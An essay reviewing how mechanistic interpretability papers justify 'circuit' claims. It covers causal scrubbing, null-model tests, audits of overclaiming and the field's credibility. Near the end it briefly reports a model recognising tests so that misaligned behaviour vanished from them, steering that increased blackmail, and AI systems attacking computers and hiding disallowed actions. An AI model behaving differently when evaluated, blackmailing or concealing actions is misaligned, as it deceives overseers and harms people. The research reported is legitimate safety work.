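To show that the practice is common, they audited ten papers, including those by Wang et al. and Conmy et al. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Eight used a validation score wholly or partly in place of an assumption. The other two were mainly critiques of such scores.

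They then had two people code 30 papers. Again they found no dedicated section, and 19 to 26 papers substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how they resolved the coders' disagreements.

The second audit is much weaker than it sounds because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract has no room for a numbered section of assumptions, so finding none in 30 abstracts is almost no evidence about the papers themselves. The coders also often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for whether it substituted a score. The ten-paper audit used the main texts, but Lin and Liu chose those papers deliberately and only one person coded them.

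Lin and Liu's coding also seems harsh on Wang and colleagues, whom they mark as having no test that could falsify an assumption. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that would show their circuit to be incomplete, found some, and reported them. But they didn't state completeness as an assumption or explain how its failure should change the claim. Lin and Liu say their position doesn't depend on how common the problem is. This seems right, because any causal claim needs assumptions, even if most papers already state them.

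### Turning a hypothesis into a test

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests the list of components, but not the researchers' claims about what those components compute. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., Redwood Research, 2022) describes a way to test both at once.

The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a small graph and matches each node to a part of the model. For example, suppose a model receives three numbers and has to say whether either of the first two is above 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines their results, and C doesn't matter. If this is true, many activations should be interchangeable. On the input (5, 6, 7), a researcher could make these swaps:

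- Give C its activation from any random input.
- Give A its activation from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is again above 3 and A supposedly ignores the other two.
- Give B its activation from (1, 9, 2), because the second number is again above 3.

D should still output "yes". But if the hypothesis is wrong about A, and A checks whether the third number is above 5, then A is active on (5, 6, 7) but not on (8, 0, 4), so the swap removes information that D may rely on. Ablating only C would not have revealed this mistake, because A, B and D would all have kept their original activations.

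Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output, makes all the permitted swaps together, and chooses the replacement inputs at random. In one of Redwood Research's tests, a single run could combine activations from 51 inputs. The researcher repeats this many times and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

The team tested the method on three claims about how a small transformer decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. The first was about which heads send important information to the output and what each one checks, and the other two were about where those heads get their information. Testing the first and second claims together recovered 88 per cent of performance, testing the first and third recovered 84 per cent, and testing all three recovered 72 per cent. A more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, so it has more chances to fail.

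They also tested the standard account of induction heads, in which one head records the previous token and a later head uses that record to find what came next. On web text where induction is likely to help, this account recovered only 35 per cent of performance, which showed that it was incomplete. The researchers built on it by letting the later head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, allowing more information from the first layer into its queries and values, and treating three heads that attend to repeated tokens as a special case. The revised hypothesis recovered 86 per cent.

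A false hypothesis can still pass. If all the dataset's landmarks in Rome are ancient, the method can't distinguish a head that detects Rome from one that detects ancient monuments. It can also overrate a hypothesis that leaves out components that only hurt performance, such as the negative name movers. It can make a swap only if the dataset contains another input with the required property.

A score of 72 per cent is also hard to interpret. In a comment on the post a few months later, a member of the team regretted having thought they knew what such numbers meant. The explanation could be mostly right with some small omissions, or it could be missing something essential.

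### Comparing the result with a null model

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested a huge number of small regions without correcting for chance matches.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that their own field has the same problem. Several of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend running the whole analysis on such networks too and comparing the scores. If $B$ is the number of random networks, the test gives

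$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one of the 20 matches the real model, the p-value rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

They trained a probe on each layer of BERT, an older language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Every probe did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, presumably because random layers still pass on a lot of information about which words are in the review. Someone who compared the probes only with guessing might have concluded that BERT had learned to represent sentiment at every layer.

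This test needs care when applied to circuits, because a language model with random weights can't do the names task and so has no preference for the right name that a circuit could preserve. Researchers can instead check whether the circuit does better than random parts of the trained model, as Shi and colleagues did for the names circuit. They would still need models without the relevant mechanism to check whether the search method finds circuits that aren't there.

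*The Dead Salmons* also mentions less drastic alternatives, such as randomising only some of the layers or using a checkpoint from partway through training. For the simplest analyses, some of these need at most one extra run of the model. Running a new circuit search on every null model could take much longer, especially with a method like ACDC that tests each edge.

*When Circuits Are Too Broad* also proposes controls on inputs and side effects. A proposed mechanism should still work after irrelevant changes of wording, fail on similar inputs that lack the relevant property, and outperform an easily found alternative of the same size. Disabling it should leave the model's other abilities intact. For the names task, researchers could reword the sentence, replace the repeated name with a third name, and check that disabling the circuit doesn't damage the model's grammar.

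Beating a null model is only a first step. In the toy case where either A or B is enough to produce "Rome", both would beat any sensible null. *The Dead Salmons* therefore recommends that when several explanations fit the evidence equally well, researchers report all of them, not just the one their method returned.

### Belonging to a circuit and having a role

Mechanistic Validity distinguishes claims about a component's identity, such as "head 9.9 belongs to the names circuit", from claims about its role, such as "head 9.9 is a name mover". To establish identity, researchers only have to show that changing the head changes the model's answer. To establish a role, they also have to show that the head's weights suit the job, that the head does this job and not others, and that the label leads to correct predictions. According to the project, the most common overclaim in the field is moving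 from identity to role without noticing.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the names circuit finds good support for the "name mover" label, because these heads' output-value weights copy names. The "induction head" label has less support in the same circuit, because Wang and colleagues didn't check those heads' weights. A single paper can justify some labels better than others, and it helps to say which ones are better supported.

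Barez and colleagues similarly say in their survey that researchers who propose a circuit of heads and MLPs should test and explain the role of each node, and that those who use a cross-layer transcoder must also show that it reproduces the original model accurately.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a higher standard by defining mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations with four properties. An explanation must concern the neural network itself, not the larger software system around it, and must refer to real parts of the network instead of convenient idealisations. It must also describe the causes step by step from input to output, without gaps. Finally, it must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible result would show it to be wrong.

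They also separate two meanings of "faithfulness". An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, which is roughly what Wang and colleagues measured. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. A pocket calculator gives the same answer as Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 plus 59, but describing the calculator's circuits wouldn't explain how Haiku's separate paths combine to give 95.

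By this standard, the names circuit is an incomplete explanation because nobody has explained what the MLPs contribute. The logit-lens part of the video paper falls further short because it doesn't test causes. Most readers probably want explanatory faithfulness from a circuit, but it is harder to measure. Causal scrubbing is one attempt to test it.

### Checking claims after publication

Even with all these tests, a mistake may be found only after publication. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how small networks learn the operations of mathematical groups. A third paper later found that each was partly right, and that their different methods had made the results hard to compare.

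Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform where researchers can keep reviewing a paper after publication by posting failed replications, small corrections and partial results that would otherwise stay in forum comments or private messages. The platform would also record what each claim depends on and warn readers if someone disproves one of its assumptions. The community would gradually write guidelines for auditors based on these discussions.

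An appendix includes a checklist for claims about minimal circuits. It covers whether the circuit is sufficient, necessary, small, and stable across random seeds and different ways of breaking ties. It also covers whether the result holds on new data, and whether the researchers intervened on the model and compared the circuit with a null baseline. Lan and colleagues had a language model apply the checklist to a toy write-up of the names circuit. The write-up passed eight of the ten items and failed the two on seeds and ties.

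Those two items matter for real papers too. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a pre-registered experiment on the names task in GPT-2 small, in which 73 per cent of pairs of defensible settings led to different statements about how the model decides. Some of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, but the figure was still 27 per cent when Mahale held size fixed.

The automated audit's obvious weakness is that the language model checks only whether the text offers evidence for each item. Lan and colleagues give a made-up example of a study that would probably pass. The study claims to have found the components that make a medical model label a patient "urgent", and its prompts, baselines and replications are sound. But it measures only the probability of "urgent". When auditors instead use the logit difference between "urgent" and "not urgent", they find that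 several of the components contribute nothing. Finding this mistake requires someone who understands the choice of metric.

### Questions for a reader or reviewer

The proposals overlap enough to combine into one list. The list starts with questions about what the authors did, because those answers determine how much the later ones can show.

1. **What is the claim?** It could be about where information sits, which components matter, what they compute, or how the whole model solves the task. If the authors use the word "circuit", they should say in which sense.
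2. **How far does it extend?** The answer should name the model, the kind of input, the corrupted prompt, the metric and the type of ablation.
3. **What did the researchers change?** They may have changed nothing, altered the input, or intervened on parts of the model.
4. **Is the circuit sufficient and necessary?** A test of necessity should allow for backups.
5. **What did they compare it with?** A good comparison could be a random subgraph of the same size, a model without the mechanism, or a cheaper method.
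6. **Is it specific?** Disabling the circuit should do less damage to other tasks, and the circuit should not produce the behaviour on inputs that don't call for it.
7. **Does the result survive reasonable changes?** These include new examples, paraphrases, another search method, and different random seeds.
8. **What shows the role of each part?** Authors who name a head after its function need evidence beyond the effect of removing it.
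9. **Which assumptions connect the evidence to the claim?** The authors should say what they would still claim if one of them failed, and which other explanations they haven't ruled out.
10. **Could a prediction have failed?** The best ones concern inputs or edits that the researchers hadn't used to find the circuit.

A paper doesn't need a good answer to every question. Researchers who can answer only the first three may still have located something useful, but they shouldn't claim to have explained it.

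### Three claims and the wording that fits them

The table applies these questions to the curve detectors of Olah and colleagues, the names circuit, and Circuit 1 from the video paper by Zhang and colleagues.

| | Curve detectors | Names circuit | Video Circuit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Ten neurons detect curves by an algorithm visible in their weights | GPT-2 small chooses the right name through 26 heads | A circuit shows where the model holds information about an object |
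| What the researchers changed | Images, and weights that they set by hand | Heads and connections between heads | Video tokens, which they replaced with an average taken from 10,000 photographs |
| Sufficient? | Roughly: the hand-set weights give similar responses | 87 per cent, with all MLPs active | No test, because it names no components |
| Comparison | Straight lines and sharp corners | Random subgraphs, in later work | Random tokens and register tokens |
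| Evidence for roles | Responses, incoming weights and later neurons all fit | Good for name movers, weaker for induction heads, none for MLPs | None |
| Main gap | Small weights and weak firing | Missing parts, and backups that ablation activates | The heads and MLPs that use the tokens |
| Wording that fits | "Strong firing almost always means a curve, and the largest weights explain roughly how" | "A set of heads that, with the MLPs, preserves most of the behaviour on these sentences" | "Naming an object depends on the video tokens that cover it" |

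The curve detectors have the best evidence for their role, because several independent kinds of evidence agree. There is less evidence that they are necessary, since none of the seven arguments for them involves removing them from the network. The weaker wording leaves open what the neurons do when they fire weakly, which is most of the time they fire.

The most important change to the names circuit claim is to say "a circuit" instead of "the circuit". Mechanistic Validity recommends this whenever researchers have used only one search procedure, because other circuits might do equally well. Its case study credits Méloux and colleagues with finding such alternatives for the names task, but their exhaustive search covered toy networks. The naïve circuit that Wang and colleagues describe is a more direct example of an alternative. Wang and colleagues could still say that the heads "probably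 work by detecting the repeated name and suppressing it", because their experiments with altered sentences support this account.

The weaker wording for Circuit 1 keeps the causal finding and the comparison with random tokens, and drops only the suggestion that the researchers found a circuit. The claim about Circuit 2 could become "the right word becomes readable with the logit lens in the later layers".

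### Objections to stricter standards

Rules like these might discourage exploration. A researcher who notices a strange attention head should be able to publish the observation without ten controls. The proposals mostly allow for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work meant to generate hypotheses, Lan and colleagues want only minimal requirements, and Lin and Liu apply their rules only to causal claims.

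That last exemption would let authors delete the word "causal", still call their result a circuit, and leave readers to assume that its parts produce the behaviour. Calling something a circuit in either of the first two senses is a causal claim, even if the authors never write "causal". A paper that does so should therefore meet the causal standard, while an exploratory paper can use a phrase like "candidate heads" instead.

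Authors can also fill in checklists without much thought. Lin and Liu accept that authors might paste in standard paragraphs about assumptions, and Lan and colleagues warn that passing a list can give a false sense of rigour. Longer lists don't solve this. In its case study, Mechanistic Validity gives the names paper a pass for matching its evidence to the level of its claims, but a table further down the same page shows no valid evidence for claims about the algorithm. If one careful assessment can reach both verdicts, reviewers who tick the same boxes may mean different things by them. Authors would find it harder to rely on a standard paragraph if they were asked for one result that would have changed their minds.

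No founding paper would pass every item, so treating the standards as conditions for publication would have kept out some of the field's best work. Mechanistic Validity has five verdicts, from "proposed" to "validated", and places the names circuit between the second and the third. The example at the top of its *Case Studies* is a toy transformer that does modular addition, arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock.

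The standards make more sense as a guide to wording. Olah's and Wang's teams were already open about the limits of their evidence, and both could meet most of the standards by rewriting a few sentences. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the right level of precision depends on what an explanation is for. A guarantee about a medical system needs more precision than an experiment on how to steer a chatbot.

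A more serious objection is that large models may not have explanations that could ever pass. In a later comment on causal scrubbing, Buck Shlegeris, one of its creators, wrote that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. The team had given up interpretability research partly because explanations scored poorly under the method. A reader of the original post had worried instead that the test might be too strict for a legitimate circuit to pass. The explanations could be poor and the test too strict. A standard that almost every explanation fails can still show how incomplete our explanations are, but it won't help us choose between two of them unless we know what the scores mean.

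### Where the proposals conflict

The list above leaves out some disagreements. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a trained network contains its own explanation, which researchers should try to recover. *The Dead Salmons* holds that there is no single correct explanation, because the best one depends on the questions we want to answer. In practice the two views lead to similar experiments, because even someone who believes in one true mechanism needs evidence that rules out the alternatives, and otherwise has to admit that more than one mechanism remains possible.

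Minimality and completeness conflict. Including the backup name movers makes the names circuit look larger than necessary, but omitting them leaves it incomplete. Authors can avoid this problem by stating whether their circuit describes only the intact model or also how the model behaves after damage.

Stability is also difficult to test. Lan and colleagues' checklist includes multiple initialisations, but comparing lists of heads is a poor test for separately trained models. Mechanistic Validity instead looks for an analogous mechanism in another model, even if it uses different parts. This better tests a claim about an algorithm. For a claim about particular heads in GPT-2 small, repeating the search on the same model with new data and settings is enough.

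The proposals also differ on timing. Lin and Liu want conferences to add their requirements to submission checklists. Lan and colleagues think nobody should rely on an audit system until researchers have tested and refined it. These positions are compatible, because authors could start listing their assumptions now, while the field works out which null models and thresholds to require.

Shlegeris would instead judge the field by whether researchers who look inside models do better at practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements used to assess it. This would reward useful work even if the explanation behind it were incomplete. But a method can succeed at such a task for reasons unrelated to the proposed circuit. The video paper's gain from amplifying attention heads may be an example. *The Dead Salmons* therefore recommends null models and estimates of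 uncertainty for practical benchmarks too.

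## What loose usage does to the field's credibility

Researchers who propose stricter standards usually assume that loose wording does damage. This raises three separate questions: how often mechanistic interpretability papers claim more than they show, whether the word "circuit" contributes to this, and whether overclaiming has reduced trust in the field. A paper can overstate its results without using the word, and the field can lose trust for reasons unrelated to vocabulary.

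### How often do claims go beyond the method?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ran a pilot study that compares the wording of claims with the methods behind them. They used the "causal ladder" of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causation. It has three rungs, which for the Colosseum sentence would be roughly:

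1. **Association:** the activations at "Colosseum" predict whether the model will answer "Rome". A probe can show this.
2. **Intervention:** changing those activations changes the answer, on average, over a set of prompts. Patching and ablation can show this.
3. **Counterfactual:** on this particular prompt, the model would have given a different answer if those activations had been different. Joshi and colleagues also put claims that a mechanism is necessary or unique on this rung.

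Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. Each claim's gap was therefore the rung of its wording minus the rung of its method, or zero if the wording was weaker than the method. "Correlates with" is on the first rung, "mediates" on the second, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" on the third. Activation patching is a second-rung method, so a paper that uses it to report "the circuit" for a task has a gap of 1. Probing is a first-rung method, so a paper that trains a probe and concludes that the model "encodes" something has a gap of 2.

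The sample was 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, read the papers, picked out the claims and assigned the rungs, using definitions that the researchers had set. One claim had no method to score, which left 185:

| Gap | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 46.5% |
| One rung | 76 | 41.1% |
| Two rungs | 23 | 12.4% |

A gap appeared in 53.5 per cent of claims (95 per cent confidence interval about 44 to 63 per cent). The average rate was highest in the 16 papers on circuit discovery, at 64 per cent, and lowest in the seven applied papers, at 35 per cent. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the text, so lack of space doesn't seem to explain the gaps.

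These figures are much less precise than they look. Seven language models repeated the scoring, and the share of claims with a gap ranged from 34 per cent for DeepSeek V3 to 66 per cent for Mistral Large. Opus 4.5, one of the seven, found gaps in only 42 per cent of claims when it worked from a fixed prompt instead of in an interactive session with human oversight. The result therefore depends more on the choice of annotator than the confidence interval suggests. Agreement between the models on the claims' wording also fell below the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

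The scoring is also harsh. "May encode" counts the same as "encodes", and a paper with "the circuit" in its abstract gets no credit for a later caveat that others may exist. Joshi and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that they wanted to measure what a hurried reader could conclude, not what the authors believed. When they stopped counting gaps that came only from "the" or from conventional verbs, the rate fell to 47 per cent.

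The paper is also inconsistent about "encodes". Its codebook for annotators puts the word on the third rung, but its checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. By the checklist's standard, a probing paper that uses the word has no gap between its claim and its evidence.

For neural networks, the third rung may not be separate from the second. A researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt and change one activation the second time, whereas a doctor can't find out what would have happened to the same patient without the drug. Joshi and colleagues list when patching amounts to a counterfactual test as an open question. Their headline figure depends heavily on the answer, because most of the gaps they found are between the second and third rungs. Even if patching does count as a counterfactual test, claims of necessity and uniqueness would need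 more evidence, because one successful patch doesn't rule out backups or rival circuits.

The pilot is good evidence that strong wording is a habit in the field, and Lin and Liu's smaller audit supports this. The pilot isn't evidence that the papers' findings are wrong, and Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to cite it as such. One of their examples is a paper that claimed to have "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm. Its wording went beyond its methods, but several groups have replicated its findings. Joshi and colleagues also recorded whether other teams had replicated each result, which could have shown whether overstated claims are replicated less often. But that comparison is disabled in their analysis script, and they report no result from it.

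### Checking the code as well as the paper

Joshi's team relied on each paper's description of its method without checking it. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tested whether such descriptions are accurate. They built MechEvalAgent, a set of AI agents that read a project's report, inspect its code and data, rerun the experiments, and test whether the findings hold for a new model or new examples.

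The agents checked 30 projects in mechanistic interpretability. They found at least one problem with reproducibility in 93 per cent of the projects, and at least one problem with coherence, such as a conclusion that the results didn't support, in 80 per cent. Only 10 per cent failed a test of whether the findings generalised.

Humans had written only ten of the 30 projects, so these aren't failure rates for published papers. AI agents had produced the other 20, half by testing hypotheses from established papers and half by exploring open questions, such as which circuits are involved in sarcasm. The rule for passing was also strict, because the evaluating agents assessed each project three times and a single failure in any run counted.

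Many of the problems were mundane, such as missing software packages or arrays of the wrong shape. Others affected the conclusions. In one project, the code meant to check whether examples were valid for the task checked only whether they appeared in a list. In another, the researchers did not report how they had selected their data, and the omission became apparent only when the agents tried to reproduce the work.

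Human judges using the same checklists agreed with MechEvalAgent on 81 to 89 per cent of items, depending on the category. The agents caught 67 of the 87 failures the humans found, and reported 51 more that the humans missed. Agreement fell to about 45 per cent on average when the agents could not run the code, or could not see it. But all three human judges co-wrote the study, and each project had only one human judge.

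This kind of checking can show that a reported result isn't real, a problem careful wording can't fix, but it can't establish whether a real result has the right name. Even if the video paper's Circuit 1 reproduced perfectly on new videos and new models, it would still not be a subgraph.

### Is "circuit" an overloaded term?

The best-known argument about vocabulary in machine learning comes from Lipton and Steinhardt's *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). They described three ways in which terms mislead:

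- A **suggestive definition** gives a technical idea a name with an everyday meaning. Readers then credit the idea with properties that nobody has argued for. Their examples include methods named after "curiosity" and "fear".
- An **overloaded term** already has a technical meaning, and researchers start using it for something else. "Deconvolution" used to mean reversing a convolution, but in deep learning it came to mean a kind of layer that does not reverse one.
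- A **suitcase word**, a phrase they took from Marvin Minsky, packs several meanings together. People can then appear to agree or disagree when they are discussing different things. One of their examples was "interpretability".

The word "circuit" suggests a wiring diagram, in which someone has listed the parts and can work out what the whole does. This was mostly justified in the 2020 sense of the word, which required researchers to give the features and the weights. The word still suggests a diagram when researchers use it in the broad sense, although nobody has drawn one.

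The charge of overloading fits "circuit" less well. The two meanings of "deconvolution" are different operations, whereas a behaviour-preserving circuit is a coarser version of the original kind, as Wang and colleagues openly said. A careful reader loses little when an author explains this. The problem arises when later papers cite both definitions as though they were the same.

"Circuit" has probably come to mean several different things. Two researchers could disagree about whether a model "has a circuit for arithmetic" and both be right, if one means that some set of heads preserves the behaviour and the other means that someone has explained the algorithm.

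It is harder to say whether the word "circuit" makes papers exaggerate. Circuit-discovery papers had the highest rate of gaps in the pilot by Joshi and colleagues, but the codebook's list of strong phrases includes "the mechanism" and "the feature" as well as "the circuit", because "the" implies that there is only one. The list also includes verbs such as "performs", but not "a circuit". Replacing "the circuit" with "the mechanism" throughout a paper would therefore leave its score unchanged. The group had only 16 papers, so the high rate could also have come from which papers the researchers happened to choose.

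The ladder would also miss almost all of the broad usage, because it measures only how strong a claim is, not whether the label fits the kind of thing found. In Circuit 1, Zhang and colleagues intervened on video tokens and concluded that the answer depends on them. The gap between that claim and its evidence could well be zero, but "circuit" still misdescribes the kind of thing they found. Joshi and colleagues complain that "circuit" refers to different quantities in different papers, which makes results hard to compare, but they didn't count how often this happens.

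The main effect of using "circuit" loosely is probably to confuse readers about what researchers have found. That is a real problem, but it differs from exaggeration, and more hedging wouldn't reduce it. "We may have found a circuit" is no clearer than "we found a circuit" if readers don't know which kind of circuit the authors mean.

### The case that trust is at risk

Joshi's team studied wording and Bai's team studied code. Neither team asked people whether they trust the field less than they used to, so the argument about trust has to rely on indirect evidence.

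Loose usage hurts the field's credibility partly because readers can't tell strong results from weak ones. Suppose a company announces that it has found and disabled the deception circuit in its model. If it means a circuit in the 2020 sense, it should be able to explain how the model computes when to deceive and predict what the model will do on new prompts. If it means a set of heads that preserves deceptive behaviour on 200 test prompts, disabling them may leave backups in place. If it means the layers in which a probe can detect deception, it may not have identified anything it could disable. An official who read only the summary would not know which of these the company had done.

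Specialists could find out by reading the technical report, but decisions about safety often involve people who won't. Joshi and colleagues give this as their reason for scoring the surface wording. Interest has also spread beyond AI laboratories. In the podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, October 2026), two quantitative analysts at Barclays discuss their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. Risk managers at a bank can't be expected to know how the meaning of "circuit" changed between 2020 and 2022.

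Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's output, offer a precedent. For several years, researchers judged them largely by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tried two simple tests. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a lot in both cases.

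Maps from a popular method called guided backpropagation hardly changed when the researchers randomised the network's upper layers. They still outlined the object, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no information about the network. Maps from plain gradients and a method called Grad-CAM did change, so the tests didn't discredit every saliency map. But people had called all of these maps explanations, and afterwards anyone who used one had to answer the objection that it might only show edges. Joshi and colleagues still cite the study when they warn against treating saliency maps as accounts of how a model generally behaves.

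Something similar could happen to circuits. If a well-known "circuit" based on attention maps turned out to be meaningless, readers who knew only the word might also doubt the curve detectors, which rest on quite different evidence.

But the analogy with saliency maps has limits. Saliency maps lost standing because some of them failed an experiment, and a more careful name wouldn't have changed the result. Circuits have already been through comparable tests. The names circuit failed the strict tests that Shi and colleagues set, and researchers went on studying circuits with a better idea of what was wrong with them.

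### The case that the harm is small

Loose labels have had benefits too. The spread of "mechanistic interpretability" gave a growing field a name that NLP researchers and newcomers from AI safety could share. A strict definition, enforced from the start, might have kept out people whose causal methods the newcomers needed. This is a better defence of using "mechanistic" loosely than of using "circuit" loosely, because people can join a field without calling their results circuits.

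Specialists judge a paper by its methods, so an ambiguous word does limited damage if the next page resolves the ambiguity. The pilot study offers some support for this, though it was not designed to test it. All seven language models agreed on the method behind 70 per cent of claims, but on the strength of the wording for only 34 per cent. If human experts are similar, they will usually agree that a team patched activations, even when they disagree about what "the circuit" implies.

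But a methods section can leave out details that experts need. The missing selection criteria that Bai and colleagues describe were discovered only during an attempt to reproduce the work. Their human judges took an average of 2.2 hours per task, even with the code and a checklist, and reviewers rarely spend that long running someone else's experiments. So the defence works best when a paper uses words loosely but is otherwise complete.

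Demand for the field's work also appears healthy. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, about a possible acquisition or partnership. Such interest doesn't establish trust, since a company may invest in an unproven method because it has no better one. Still, a general collapse in the field's credibility would probably have put OpenAI off.

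An experiment could settle more of this than these indirect signs can. Researchers could show machine learning specialists and policy staff the same result, described as "the circuit", "a circuit" or "important heads", and ask them to predict what disabling those parts would do. They could then reveal that another team had failed to replicate the result and ask how much the participants trusted other work on circuits. Answers to the first question would show whether the word misleads people, and answers to the second would show whether one failed replication damages the reputation of other circuit research.

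### Why leading groups changed course

The most prominent people to lose confidence in the field give reasons other than loose vocabulary. This suggests that loose vocabulary may not have seriously damaged the field.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It lists technical obstacles, including superposition, backup mechanisms that obscure the effect of an ablation, and the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders. The team also thought that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, when large models reason at length and act as agents. Wiblin introduces Nanda's view more bluntly, as a warning that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

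For example, the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with few features. These measurements improved, but nobody knew what a given error meant for understanding the model. When the team tried practical tasks instead, the results were often disappointing. For instance, they had expected a classifier built on these features to handle unfamiliar data better, but it mostly didn't.

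Researchers used a simpler method than circuit analysis to show that a test result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was misleading. Before releasing the model, Anthropic found that its rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to zero, but the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to build a direction associated with being evaluated. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8 per cent. Autoencoder features did no better than this direction.

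Nanda's team said that such work no longer counts as mechanistic interpretability, and added, "Semantics are unimportant here." They did worry that researchers fool themselves, and they recommend testing an insight in terms that don't come from interpretability. For example, showing that a feature is "causally meaningful" and looks like awareness of being tested provides only weak evidence. It is better to show that a vector made from prompts about testing makes the model blackmail people more often. A researcher who describes every result in terms of features and circuits may not notice that none of the results predicts anything else. This is the closest the team comes to blaming vocabulary, but the argument applies just as much to terms that everyone defines carefully.

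In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision*, one outside critic faulted the field's judgement and another its ambition, but neither mentioned the meaning of "circuit". The first, a long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, thanked Nanda for changing course openly, but thought the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Olah for the approach's long dominance. The second thought the team's new plan too modest, because great discoveries usually come from curiosity and few of them could have been justified in advance. Someone replied that most progress comes in small steps.

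One technical reason for pessimism may have been a mistake. The car detector in *Zoom In* seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons to save space. Cammarata, who found this circuit with Olah in 2019, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they misread it. If the network were storing the car feature in that combination of neurons, some later neuron should read it back out, and none does. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer design features and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

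In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. The exact figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job. The essay is informal, and Cammarata works for Goodfire, which benefits if networks are easy to understand. If the argument is right, though, an example that helped to convince the field that networks are tangled was wrong, even though it used "circuit" in the strictest sense. That precision made the error possible to find, because Cammarata could look for the missing neuron once *Zoom In* had named the features and shown the connections.

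Anthropic's reasons for its own change of direction are mostly practical. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the company's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so researchers can't rely on reading it. Another is the need to explain why AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions.

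The new work may make loose terms more harmful, though Lindsey doesn't attribute the shift to them. Lindsey wants these investigations to include "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment". When a laboratory tells the public why its model attacked a computer system, most people won't read the methods section. If the explanation refers to a circuit, the laboratory will have to say there what its researchers found and what happened when they changed it.
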